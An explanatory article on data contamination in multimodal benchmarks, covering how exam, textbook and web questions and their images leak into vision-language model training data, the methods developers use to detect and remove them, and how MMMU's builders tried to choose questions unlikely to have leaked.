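# Data contamination in multimodal benchmarks built from web pages, exam papers and textbooks

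## What counts as contamination when a test question includes an image?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers use it to measure what an AI model can do and to compare it with other models, but the comparison is unreliable if one of the models was trained on the questions. Contamination is the presence of a test item, or part of one, in a model's training data. It became a common concern once developers began training language models on text from across the web, where many benchmarks also appear.

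Contamination is more complicated for vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, because the picture and words in a test item can enter the training data separately. Many well-known VLM benchmarks also draw on exam papers, textbooks and educational websites, where developers look for training material.

### How developers train and test a VLM

*MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical vision-language model (VLM) as an encoder that turns a picture into numerical features, a connector that converts those features into a form a language model can process alongside words, and the language model itself.

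Developers first train the language model, or language backbone, on text alone. In image-text training, the VLM then learns to predict the captions of many pictures. Instruction tuning follows, using questions and requests paired with good answers. Fu and colleagues note that developers can make this material by adapting existing visual question-answering datasets, some of which are also used as benchmarks. In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, the data-curation company DatologyAI (2026) lists two later phases. One tunes the model towards answers that people prefer, and the other rewards answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Exam questions with answer keys are well suited to that last phase.

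Benchmarks are usually divided into splits. Developers train on the training split, choose their settings on the validation split and report a score on the test split, which the model should not have seen. *Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, a school-level benchmark with 12,726 training items, 4,241 validation items and 4,241 test items. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) introduced a college-level benchmark with no training split. It has 150 development questions to serve as worked examples in a prompt, 900 validation questions and 10,500 test questions.

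### Which parts of an item can leak

*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) represents a test item as a triple (x, i, y), where x is the question text, including any options, i is the image, and y is the correct answer. Contamination is "unimodal" if x or (x, y) appears in the backbone's pretraining text, and "cross-modal" if (x, i) or (x, i, y) appears in the image-text data. Plainer names are text-only and image-text contamination.

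Suppose a biology textbook has a cross-section of the human heart with the chambers labelled P, Q, R and S, followed by the question "Which chamber pumps blood into the aorta?" Options A to D are the four letters in order, and the correct answer is C, chamber R. Anyone who has studied biology knows that the left ventricle pumps blood into the aorta, but the test-taker must still find the left ventricle in this drawing and read its label.

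If a web crawler, a program that copies pages in bulk, saved the end-of-chapter questions as plain text but dropped the figures and the answer key, the pretraining data contains only the question text x. The model learns nothing from it about which letter is right. If the crawler saved the key too, the data contains the question with its answer, (x, y), and the model can answer "C" without seeing the figure. Knowledge of anatomy alone could not have given it that letter, which depends on how the illustrator labeled the drawing. The model presumably learns to connect question and answer more easily from a revision website that prints the solution under each question than from a textbook with its key two hundred pages later.

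If the image-text data includes a scan of the textbook page, again without the key, the contamination is of the (x, i) type. The model has processed this drawing alongside this question and may interpret it more reliably than an unfamiliar one, but it still has to work out the answer. A homework-help page with the figure, the question and a solution supplies the full triple (x, i, y). This case is the most damaging because the model can answer "C" by recognizing the wording or the picture, without locating the ventricle.

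The type of leak does not always match the training stage. Some models learn from text and images together from the start, and Song and colleagues point out that whole items can then enter during pretraining. Text-only contamination also passes between developers, because a company that builds a VLM on another developer's backbone inherits any test questions the backbone has absorbed. DatologyAI acknowledges that its filter for image-text data cannot remove them.

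The image can also leak without the question, a case that Song and colleagues' two categories do not cover. If the heart drawing came from an encyclopedia page whose caption identifies R as the left ventricle, the model has learned from the caption what it was supposed to recognize in the drawing, even though it never saw the question. If the caption reads only "The human heart", the model has gained little beyond some familiarity with the drawing.

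Researchers disagree about whether a training example must match both the image and the text of a test question to count as contamination. DatologyAI requires a close match on both, because datasets often reuse an image with new questions, which DatologyAI considers legitimate training material, and because a stock question such as "What is the title of this chart?" appears with thousands of unrelated charts. Pathology researchers take a stricter view. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) traced patient codes through public collections of microscope slides and found that 92.3% to 100% of the cases in the benchmarks were also in the training sets. Models were consistently more accurate on the leaked slides than on clean ones.

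Both positions make sense for their own material. A chart supports many unrelated questions, whereas many questions about a tumour slide depend on the patient's diagnosis, so an earlier question about the same slide can reveal the answer to a new one. How much a training image reveals about test answers depends on the text that accompanied it and on how closely the possible questions about it are related.

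### Source overlap, subject knowledge and shortcuts

Source overlap can also raise a score, and it looks much like contamination. It occurs when the test and the training data draw on the same kind of material or the same collection, but nobody has shown that any item is in both. AI2D, a benchmark of primary-school science diagrams, is a likely example. *A Diagram Is Worth A Dozen Images* (Kembhavi et al., 2016) collected its images by searching Google Images for terms from science textbook chapter titles. *From Terminology to Diagrams* (2026) took concepts from middle-school science curricula, retrieved matching diagrams from the web and turned 194,071 of them into training material for VLMs. Two such searches could easily return the same drawing of a food web, but only comparing the images would show whether they did.

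Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, made such a comparison for SLAKE, a set of questions about clinical images. They searched for near-matches among 1.85 million figures from medical articles, a collection they describe as standard in biomedical VLM training. One image-comparison model flagged 19.8% of the SLAKE images and a stricter one flagged 4.2%. They then inspected the 20 most strictly flagged images by eye. Apart from at most one ambiguous case, the matching figures showed the same type of scan from the same angle, but of a different patient. Judged by an automatic similarity score alone, these matches would have counted as leakage. A model trained on these figures has not been trained on the test images themselves, though training on such similar pictures may make it score higher than it would on images from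 an unfamiliar hospital.

Answering from subject knowledge is different from contamination. If the options in the heart question were names instead of letters, so that C read "left ventricle", any model that had learned basic anatomy could answer without the image. The question would fail as a test of vision, even though nothing had leaked. In *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) likewise list good language skills and familiarity with a type of task among the things that raise scores without being contamination.

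A shortcut is a cue in the question or the options that gives away the answer. The correct option might be the only one written as a full sentence, or the answer might be "yes" far more often than "no". *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives the example of questions that begin "Do you see a ...", where the right answer is often "yes". A model can exploit such a pattern even if the test was not in its training data.

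*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), which introduces a pathology benchmark, counts option shortcuts, give-away wording and questions that a text-only model can answer above chance as "question-side" contamination. It exempts the background expectations a pathologist brings to a slide, on the ground that real diagnosis depends on them. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the definition, since a text-only model with sound medical expectations will also beat chance on many questions. The broad label is useful for cleaning up a benchmark, because all these faults let a model answer correctly without the slide. It is less useful for choosing a remedy, because deleting every copy of a test item from the training data does not remove the item's shortcuts.

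Researchers also disagree about whether overlap must raise a model's score to count as contamination. Cheng and colleagues find no unified definition in the field and cite work that reserves the word for overlap that improves performance. It is clearer to use "contamination" for the overlap itself and "inflation" for its effect, the part of a score that would vanish if the model had never seen the test items. The heart question without its key is contamination with little or no inflation.

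### Why the official training split still matters

Models are allowed to train on a benchmark's training split, since that is what the split is for. Lu and colleagues, for example, trained several of their comparison models on ScienceQA's training split before testing them. It becomes a problem when a results table compares such a model with one that wasn't trained on the split.

Song and colleagues added 2,000 ScienceQA training items to the tuning data of LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, and its accuracy on the test split rose from 61.4% to 64.3%. With the answer options reshuffled, the gain was still 2.3 points, so memorizing option positions explains little of it. This is one model and one benchmark, but a gain is to be expected given how ScienceQA was built. Its 21,208 items contain only 9,122 different questions, and Lu and colleagues divided the items at random, so many test questions must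 also appear in the training split with the same wording but a different picture or set of options.

Song and colleagues also count exposure to the training split as contamination. Most developers would call this ordinary training, and the distinction is worth keeping because a developer can report using a training split and readers can allow for it. Without such a report, readers cannot tell whether a score reflects practice on the training split or general ability. The problem is worst for popular photo collections such as COCO, which, as *From Pixels to Prompts* notes, researchers have reused as both training data and tests.

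### How often a model has seen an item

So far an item has been either in the training data or not. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, add a quantity, the degree of contamination. For an item z and a model that passes over its training data n times,

degree(z) = (number of copies of z in the training data) × n.

If three websites carry the complete heart item and the developer trains for two passes, the degree is 6. Park and colleagues assume that a model is more likely to memorize an item of higher degree and will then do worse on altered versions of it, though not necessarily in proportion. The measure suits experiments in which researchers deliberately contaminate a model and control the number of passes. It is harder to apply to a commercial model because it counts only exact copies. A translated question, a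 cropped scan or a text-only copy with its answer would add nothing to the degree, although each may help the model. Cheng and colleagues cite findings that model size, learning rate and the position of the leaked data in training also affect how far a model exploits what it has seen.

### The main benchmarks

The table lists the benchmarks most relevant to the questions that follow. The sizes of the three medical sets are those of the test splits that Xu and colleagues used. The number of AI2D diagrams comes from *AI2D-RST* (2019), a later corpus based on AI2D.

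| Benchmark | Year | Size | Source of the material | Answers public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 2022 | 21,208 questions, 10,332 with an image | Problems from IXL Learning, an online school platform | Yes |
| AI2D | 2016 | 4,903 diagrams, over 15,000 questions | Diagrams from web searches; questions by paid crowd workers | Yes |
| MathVista | 2023 | – | Existing datasets plus new items | – |
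| MMMU | 2023 | 11,550 questions | College exams, quizzes, textbooks, online sources | Yes; test answers since February 2026 |
| MMMU-Pro | 2024 | A filtered part of MMMU | MMMU, with extra answer options | Yes |
| MMStar | 2024 | 1,500 questions | Earlier benchmarks, including MMMU and AI2D | Yes |
| SLAKE | 2021 | 1,061 questions (English test split) | Clinical images | Yes |
| PathVQA | 2020 | 6,719 questions (test split) | Scans from pathology textbooks | Yes |
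| VQA-RAD | 2018 | 451 questions (test split) | Radiology images | Yes |

MMMU was long the exception in the last column. Its team scored test submissions on a server from December 2023 and released the test answers only on 12 February 2026, according to the *MMMU Benchmark* page.

The rows also share items. Yue, Zheng and colleagues built *MMMU-Pro* from MMMU by removing the questions that text-only models could answer and adding more options to the rest. In a copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, the item names refer to MMMU's validation and test splits. A developer who trains on MMMU's validation questions has therefore also trained on part of MMMU-Pro. The answers to those validation questions were public years before the answers to the test split.

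## How do exam, textbook and web questions get into training data, and can developers remove them?

Test items usually enter training data by accident. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, lists three routes: web pages that quote benchmark items, synthetic data that developers build from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include test splits. Questions taken from exams and textbooks can also enter from their original sources, which were often online before the benchmark was.

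### Source pages that crawlers saved first

*MMEvalPro* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists textbooks, educational websites and research papers as sources that benchmarks and training data share, but this doesn't show that the same questions appear in both. According to *Section 6*, a page of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks), Anthropic found that a large fraction of MMMU-Pro's images had entered the model's training data through textbooks and homework sites. MMMU-Pro dates from 2024, but a figure on a homework site may be years older, so a developer could block every download of the benchmark and still collect its images.

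Whether a model sees a question's figures during training depends on how the corpus stores web pages. Interleaved corpora such as OBELICS and MMC4 keep a page's text and images together, so they can supply complete questions, while a plain-text crawl would lose the figures.

PDF corpora matter especially for exam papers and textbooks, which often circulate as PDFs. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes training the language model Soofi S partly on two such corpora, FinePDFs and the PDF pool of Dolma 3, because ordinary web crawls contain too few books, reports and papers. The model learns from the extracted text, so an exam paper in these corpora would cause text-only contamination.

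Other collections keep the page as an image. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of 24 million training samples for VLMs, including 15,194 images from books and 228,864 from other documents, which the VLM learns to transcribe. If these images included an exam page, a question and its figure would enter the training data together, most likely without the answer key.

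### Copies on data-sharing sites

Once a benchmark is public, copies spread across data hubs, code repositories and project websites. Papers also print sample items, often with the picture and the answer, and PDF corpora collect papers, though this exposes only the few items that a paper shows. (A model with web access can also look up such copies during the test, which is a separate problem from training.)

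FineVision shows how these copies get into a training collection. Wiedmann and colleagues gathered more than 200 datasets from Hugging Face, GitHub, cloud drives and project pages. They found three commonly circulated variants of AI2D and merged them into one subset of 4,858 images, nearly as many as the 4,903 diagrams in the whole benchmark. Unless the subset counts some diagrams twice, it must include nearly all of those used in the test questions.

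FineVision's copy of PathVQA almost certainly includes the benchmark's test split, with images and answers. The copy has 32,632 questions, and the title of the PathVQA paper gives the size of the full dataset as "30000+ questions", of which 6,719 form the test split. A developer who trains on unmodified FineVision and then reports a PathVQA score is probably testing the model on its own training data. One of FineVision's two ScienceQA subsets has 19,208 items, more than the 16,967 in that benchmark's training and validation splits together, so it must either repeat items or include some from the test split.

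### Old items in new benchmarks

Benchmarks such as MMStar and MathVista reuse material from older datasets, so any of that material already in training data is exposed before the new benchmark is released. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a VLM by the Chinese video company Kuaishou, counts the samples in three open training collections that duplicate benchmark images. Infinity Onevision had the most matches, with 3,056 samples matching MMStar, 2,827 matching MathVista, 902 matching AI2D and 331 matching MMMU.

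MMStar has about two matches for each of its 1,500 questions. MMMU has little more than one for every three questions, even if Kuaishou compared only the 900 validation questions. One would expect this difference if recycling were a main cause, since MMMU's builders collected their questions from exams and textbooks instead of older datasets. The counts don't measure how many of the matching samples also contain the same question.

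*20/20 Vision Language Models* supports the same conclusion. DatologyAI removed 0.19% of its training documents because both their image and text matched a test item. Most often, the match was with VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs (0.071% of the corpus), or MathVista (0.064%). Both benchmarks take images from the same sources as common training datasets.

Datasets with different names sometimes contain the same pictures. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which trains a model to match Vietnamese captions to images, compared the test images of one Vietnamese caption dataset, KTVIC, with the training images of another, UIT-OpenViIC. Of KTVIC's 558 test images, 401 (71.9%) were near-duplicates of those training images. Because training data was scarce, the researchers removed the duplicates from the test set rather than the training set, which left 157 test images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*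 (2025) found that every dataset it examined had images shared between its own training and test splits, so a developer who trains only on the official training split can still train on test images.

### Paraphrased items in synthetic data

Developers often have a language model rewrite existing questions to produce more training data. The Soofi S team did this with the training splits of 25 text benchmarks, in English and German, and called the result QA-base. In July 2026 Droste and colleagues disclosed that QA-base also contained paraphrased test questions from GPQA, a text-only benchmark of graduate-level science.

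GPQA got into the training data because of how its questions are labelled on Hugging Face. It has no training split, but all its questions are in a single split with the default name "train". The team's software chose splits by name, so it took the whole test. Three other benchmarks got in through the same fault.

The mistake was not apparent from the training records. Accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond subset rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% during the late training phase that included QA-base. This 11.1-point gain looked ordinary because the model also gained 18.3 points on a coding benchmark and 9.0 on a set of science and mathematics questions over the same period. Some of the gain presumably reflects the same general improvement, so it does not measure how much contamination inflated the score. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data pool for that phase. The problem became known only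 because the team had published the dataset and outsiders read it.

The team withdrew its GPQA scores and released a corrected QA-base. To address the cause, it now checks every dataset against a list of permitted splits. It also screens its final training mixtures for runs of words that match test questions, though this would probably have missed these items because they were paraphrased and partly in German. A multimodal benchmark with a single mislabelled split could enter a VLM's instruction data in the same way.

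Reworded copies are common even without such an accident. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched training data for semantic duplicates (the same problem in different words) and found them for 78% of the programming problems from CodeForces. It also found exact duplicates for half of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic. Both are text benchmarks. A reworded exam question about a figure is harder to find because the search must also establish that the figure is the same.

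### How developers search for test text

Decontamination means searching the training data for test items and removing them before training. The usual method for text compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word fragments. *K2-Horizon* indexed the 8-grams of 208 benchmarks and deleted every training document that contained any of them. This removed 0.026% of documents in the worst-affected part of the data. It used 8-grams instead of its tool's default of 5-grams so that a match would need a longer overlap. Longer runs produce fewer accidental matches but can miss copies with small edits.

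DatologyAI measures how much of a test item a training document contains. If N(e) is the set of n-grams in test item e, with question and answer joined together, and N(t) is the set in training document t, then

C(e → t) = |N(e) ∩ N(t)| / |N(e)|.

The score is the share of the test item's n-grams that also occur in the document. Dividing by the number of n-grams in the test item alone keeps the score high when a short question appears inside a long worked solution. DatologyAI uses four-word n-grams, or three-word n-grams for items of fewer than ten words, and by default treats a score of 0.8 or more as a text match.

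Without its options, the heart question from the first section, "Which chamber pumps blood into the aorta?", and its answer, "C", contain eight words and six runs of three. A homework page that prints the question and answer word for word scores 6/6. If the page gives the answer as "R", the label on the drawing, one run no longer matches and the score is 5/6, or 0.83, which still counts as a match. If the page says "sends" instead of "pumps", three runs no longer match, the score falls to 0.5 and the document stays in the training data. A German translation would score zero and stay in the data too.

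By contrast, many short questions are stock phrases that match unrelated documents. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), which describes the training of a multimodal reasoning model, therefore excludes questions of fewer than 50 characters from its text search. It also treats any n-gram that appears in more than 20 training rows as a template. The heart question has 41 characters without its options, so this kind of text search would skip it and the image check would have to find the copy.

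To catch paraphrases and translations, a developer has to compare meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on two language models from the chip company NVIDIA, combines n-gram overlap with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Both methods flag possible matches liberally, and a language model then judges each one. This removed 20,671 samples, around 0.09% of the post-training data, which matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of those checked. The 0.09% figure alone may therefore understate the contamination, because a tiny share of the training data can cover a noticeable share of a test.

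NVIDIA applied this search to post-training data, which is far smaller than a pretraining corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a fully open language model, also limited its search, focusing on midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, and the long-context training that followed. The search focused on these stages because earlier research suggests that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. This is a sensible use of limited computing time, but it leaves exam pages in the main web crawl. Outsiders can search open corpora themselves. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* publishes contamination rates for text benchmarks in several open corpora and lets users submit new benchmarks to check.

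### How developers search for test images

The simplest image check compares cryptographic hashes, short codes that change completely if a file changes at all. It finds identical files but misses a picture that somebody has resized or saved again.

A perceptual hash tolerates such changes. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes the usual method. The program reduces the picture to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. It then applies a mathematical transform that separates broad patterns of light and dark from fine detail, and keeps the 64 values that describe the broadest patterns. It records a 1 for each value above their median and a 0 for each value below. The Hamming distance between two pictures is the number of positions at which their 64-digit codes differ.

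Matching images by their hash codes works well for a recompressed photograph but less well for textbook material. Cropping a figure shifts its contents and changes the code. A scan of the full page around the heart drawing also has a different code from the benchmark image, because the scan is mostly text and the benchmark contains only the drawing. The hash also discards most fine detail, including small labels, so two versions of the heart drawing could have nearly the same code even if R marks the left ventricle in one and the right atrium in the other.

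Every such method needs a threshold, and the number of matches depends on it. *Bee* (2025), which introduces a training set of 15 million samples, reports that two of 66,682 test samples had an image with the same hash as one in the training set. When the developers allowed one, two or three differing bits, the number rose to 4, 14 and 29. Most of the additional matches were in MathVision, a benchmark of mathematics-competition problems. Different line drawings on a white background can have similar hashes, so some of these matches may be false.

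False matches can far outnumber real ones. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a cell-biology benchmark, compared 4,428 test images with 327,601 training images. A single perceptual hash with a threshold of 6 flagged 22,768 pairs. Requiring two different hashes to agree left 45 pairs, none of which were duplicates. For satellite images, *Seeing the Right Context* (2026) reports three flagged pairs, all of which turned out to show different scenes when checked by eye.

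A strict threshold can instead miss altered copies. Keye-VL's developers compare the positions of the 1s in two images' hashes and require a Jaccard similarity (the number of shared positions divided by the number that appear in either hash) above 0.95. They expect this to catch crops and local edits. But if their hash uses the median in the usual way, every hash has 32 ones, and two different hashes share at most 31 positions out of 33, or 0.94. The filter would then find only images with identical hashes. The counts in the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

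Embedding search can recognize a picture after heavier changes. A neural network turns each image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the program computes the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (2025), which built a collection of Southeast Asian images, found that embeddings identified duplicates much better than perceptual hashing. Still, the best of its three networks reached a precision of 59.33%, so about four in ten of the pairs it flagged were not duplicates. CLIP, a widely used network trained to match images with captions, reached 32.67%.

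Networks also differ in what they treat as similar, so a threshold set for one doesn't apply to another. Even papers that use the same network choose different thresholds. *FineVision* and *ViCLIP-OT* both use SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images, but *FineVision* sets the threshold at 0.95 and *ViCLIP-OT* at 0.8. At 0.95, *FineVision* still found false matches between charts that had the same template but different numbers, and it missed matching hand drawings that scored just below the threshold. Both errors matter for exam questions, which often include charts and diagrams.

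Some developers filter images by source rather than appearance. *ViCo* (2026), which trains models to reproduce charts as code, excludes from training any chart whose research paper also supplied a test chart, where it has the papers' identifiers. This catches cropped or recoloured figures that a hash would miss, but it needs source records that scanned worksheets rarely have. Researchers must also decide what counts as the same source. For the pathology benchmarks described earlier, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* found that training and test data shared hospitals even more often than they shared patients, so removing the shared patients would still leave overlap between hospitals.

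### Why a similar image is not a leaked item

These limits affect how to interpret one of the largest published overlap figures. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, compared three general VLM benchmarks (SEED-Bench, MMBench and MME) with three collections of captioned images (LAION-100M, CC3M and COCO). They counted a test image as contaminated if its CLIP similarity to a training image exceeded 0.9. For each such pair, they asked GPT-4 whether the training image's caption was enough to answer the test question, and if so, counted the item as image-text contamination. The highest rates were 84.46% for images alone and 33.13% for image and text.

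The 84.46% is best read as the share of test images with a lookalike in the training data. Some of these lookalikes are real copies. Yang and colleagues show examples of test images that are also in the training sets, and benchmark builders often reuse COCO photographs. They also note that developers train on far more than 100 million images, so a larger search would find more matches. But because CLIP is trained on captions, it places pictures of the same subject close together, and photographs of two different dogs on different lawns could plausibly pass the threshold. *ViCo* uses a slightly lower CLIP threshold, 0.88, to remove charts with a similar layout.

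The image-text figure is more informative, since a caption that answers the question could help a model, but it doesn't show that the question was in the training data. Suppose the test asks "What animal is this?" about a photo of a dog, and the training data includes a photo of a different dog with the caption "a dog on a lawn". The caption answers the question, but a model that learns from it has learned to recognize dogs, which is what the benchmark is meant to test. Under the definitions in the first section, this pair is source overlap. It would be contamination if the training image were the test image.

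A similar image in the training data helps a model even less with exam questions. CLIP may score two cross-sections of the heart as almost identical even though their labels differ, so a model that remembered the answer from one could get the other wrong. The SLAKE scans described earlier are a medical example, since their closest matches came from other patients. Yang and colleagues use their figures to argue for automatically altering test questions, and the case for doing so holds even if some matches aren't copies.

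### What happened when researchers removed the matches

Wiedmann and colleagues also tested how removing benchmark images from training data affects scores. They compared the images in FineVision and three older open collections with those in 66 benchmarks, and removed every training image with an SSCD similarity of 0.95 or more to a benchmark image. They trained the same small VLM (460 million parameters) on each collection before and after the removal. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, including MMMU, ScienceQA, AI2D and MMStar.

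| Training collection | Images | Share flagged | Average score before removal | Drop after removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | 38.9 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | 35.9 | 2.7 |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | 44.6 | 3.7 |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | 49.6 | 1.6 |

FineVision has the lowest rate partly because it is so large. Its 1.02% comes to about 176,000 flagged images, nearly three times the roughly 61,000 in The Cauldron. The rate also predicts the effect poorly, since Cambrian-7M has a smaller flagged share than The Cauldron but lost more. The effect probably depends more on which benchmarks the flagged images belong to, and whether their questions come with them, than on how many there are.

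The last column may overstate score inflation, because the search also removed charts that only resembled test charts, and losing relevant training data can lower a score too. A comparison run that removed equally relevant images with no match in any test would separate the two effects. The column may also understate inflation, because the search compared only images. It left in place reworded copies of test questions in the text-only subsets, figures that SSCD failed to match, and anything the language backbone had already learned. The drops are too small to change the order of the four collections.

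The public version of FineVision still contains the flagged images, although the paper describes the dataset as decontaminated. Wiedmann and colleagues left the images in because similarity alone does not prove contamination. Developers who want them removed have to filter the data themselves, using the tools and benchmark embeddings that Wiedmann and colleagues published.

### What developers disclose

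Several VLM reports from 2025 and 2026 describe their image checks in enough detail to compare. These include *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), a study of reasoning in VLMs, and *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), on a small VLM for phones and similar devices.

| Work | Image check | What counts as a match | Result disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* | Perceptual hash | Jaccard similarity above 0.95 | Matches per benchmark in three open collections |
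| *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* | Image hash | Overlapping hash values | 0% overlap with ten benchmarks |
| *Bee* | Image hash | 0 to 3 differing bits | 2 to 29 of 66,682 test samples |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | SSCD embedding | Similarity of at least 0.95 | 1.02% of training images, left in the release |
| *20/20 Vision Language Models* | DINOv2 embedding plus text | At least 0.95 for images and 0.8 for text, by default | 0.19% of training documents removed |
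| *VisionPsy-Nano* | Two perceptual hashes | At most 5 differing bits | Overlapping images per benchmark, removed |
| *M3OPD-Reasoner* | File hash and perceptual hash | At most 4 of 64 bits, confirmed by at most 10 of 256 | 635 image rows and 592 video rows removed |

The results in the last column can't be ranked, because some developers count training samples, others count test items, and each uses a different threshold. A low number may mean that the data is clean or that the search missed matches. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* concludes from its zero that there was no risk of contamination, but a comparison of image hashes can't establish that, because it doesn't cover cropped figures, text-only copies or the data that went into the model before the researchers began their own training. Reports would be easier to compare if they gave the share of each benchmark's items with a match,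 as NVIDIA does for text, and how many of the matches proved real on inspection.

DatologyAI's approach is the most careful of these for question-and-answer items, because it tests image and text together and adjusts its thresholds for individual benchmarks after a language model has checked a sample of the matches. Its most obvious gap is that a training document containing a test question and its answer but no picture can't match on the image, so it stays in the training data. For benchmarks with little usable text, such as those where a model must point at an object, DatologyAI relies on the image alone and raises the similarity threshold to 0.995.

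Developers of closed models publish less about their data. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, another page of the third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic filters training images by perceptual hash, but some leakage is inevitable. Anthropic therefore tested the model on new variants of the questions in CharXiv, a benchmark of charts from research papers. It could not easily make equally difficult variants of MMMU-Pro, so it left that score out of the system card.

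## How far do varied sources and careful annotation protect a benchmark?

Developers cannot find every copy of a test item in their training data, so some benchmark builders try to choose questions that are unlikely to be there. MMMU documents its attempt in detail, but most of its checks concerned the quality of the questions rather than whether a model had seen them.

### How the MMMU team collected its questions

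Yue and colleagues looked for university subjects in which images regularly carry useful information. They ruled out a few, such as law and linguistics, because they could not find enough suitable questions, and settled on 30 subjects in six disciplines. They recruited more than 50 university students, including some of the paper's co-authors, to collect questions in their own fields. The students took questions from major textbooks and online resources and wrote new ones where necessary. The annotation protocol, printed as an appendix, also lists quizzes and other study materials as sources and includes an instruction to use diverse sources.

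To guard against contamination, the team advised annotators to pick questions whose answers were not immediately available, such as those answered in a separate document or at the end of a textbook.

The students collected about 13,000 questions. Software flagged questions with similar wording or similar source URLs as possible duplicates, and the team reviewed them. Co-authors corrected formatting and typing errors. The team then sorted the questions into four levels of difficulty and dropped the easiest level, about 10% of the total. This left 11,550 questions. Of the roughly 1,450 questions removed, about 1,300 were dropped because they were too easy. Duplicates and all other faults account for perhaps 150, although the starting figures are too rounded for a precise count.

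The duplicate check compares MMMU's questions with each other. It keeps the same problem from counting twice and from appearing in both the validation set, whose answers were public, and the test set. It does not show whether the questions were in any model's training data, because the team did not compare them with a training corpus. Nor do the protocol's other quality controls, in which a second group of reviewers vetted the annotations and audited random samples.

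Careful formatting may even make copies harder for developers to find. Annotators stored every question in a standard file, with formulas typeset in LaTeX code. A worksheet that prints the same formula in ordinary notation shares fewer n-grams with the benchmark question, but training on the worksheet may still help a model answer it.

### Keeping the answer away from the question

The advice about answers is plausible because models learn from text in stretches of limited length. Suppose the textbook with the heart question prints "14. C" in a key two hundred pages later. If the question and the key fall into different stretches, the model is unlikely to link the "C" with the heart drawing, especially if every chapter has a question 14. The protection weakens when developers train on very long documents, since one stretch may then hold the whole book.

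The protocol gives another, less convincing reason for recommending hidden answers, as a way to test whether models can "comprehend and synthesize information from diverse and challenging sources". A model taking the test receives only the question and the image, so where the publisher printed the answer doesn't affect how hard the question is.

A larger weakness is that an annotator sees only one copy of a question, and another copy may include the answer. Exam boards sometimes publish questions and answers together. Macao Four Higher Education Institutions (2023) released the English paper of their joint admission exam in a file titled "Examination Paper and Suggested Answer". According to an undated Asia Times article, Chinese authorities had agreed to publish that year's papers for the gaokao, the national college entrance exam, with suggested answers.

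Revision websites also bring separate documents back together. Maths Genie's *Edexcel GCSE Chinese Paper 3 (Higher)* (2023) offers a British school exam and its mark scheme in a split screen. The pair may not reach a model's training text this way, because the page loads its documents as PDFs and a simple crawler would save little except the menu. It is more likely to enter through a forum post in which somebody has typed out the question and the solution.

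Yue and colleagues do not report how many questions followed the advice. Many may not have, since 2,035 questions (17.6%) in the finished benchmark come with an explanation of the answer. Annotators probably copied most of these explanations from their sources, because the protocol calls for one only where it already exists. For example, one of the protocol's sample questions asks for the area of a logo drawn on a grid, and its explanation begins "We see these lines split the figure into five squares", although the question mentions no such lines. The annotator most likely copied this from a worked solution with its own drawing. Some of these solutions may have been in separate manuals, as the team intended, but a page that explains an exam problem usually includes the problem too.

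### What a variety of sources changes

Using many sources looks like a safeguard because no single leak can expose the whole benchmark. A simple model makes clear what this achieves. Suppose that n sources each supply the same number of questions. Each source either enters the training data completely, with probability p, or stays out, and the sources are independent of each other. Let Xᵢ be 1 if source i leaks and 0 if it does not. The leaked share of the benchmark is

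S = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n.

Each Xᵢ has an expected value of p, so the expected value of S is np/n = p, however many sources there are. Each Xᵢ has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of S is np(1 − p)/n², or p(1 − p)/n, and

standard deviation of S = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The table gives the results for p = 0.3.

| Sources | Expected leaked share | Standard deviation | Chance that nothing leaks | Chance that more than half leaks |
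|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 17% | 16% |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.002% | 0.6% |

A benchmark drawn from a single source is either entirely clean or entirely exposed. If it draws equally on thirty sources, each with an independent 30% chance of having leaked, its builders can be almost certain that some of it has leaked and fairly confident that the leaked share is near 30%.

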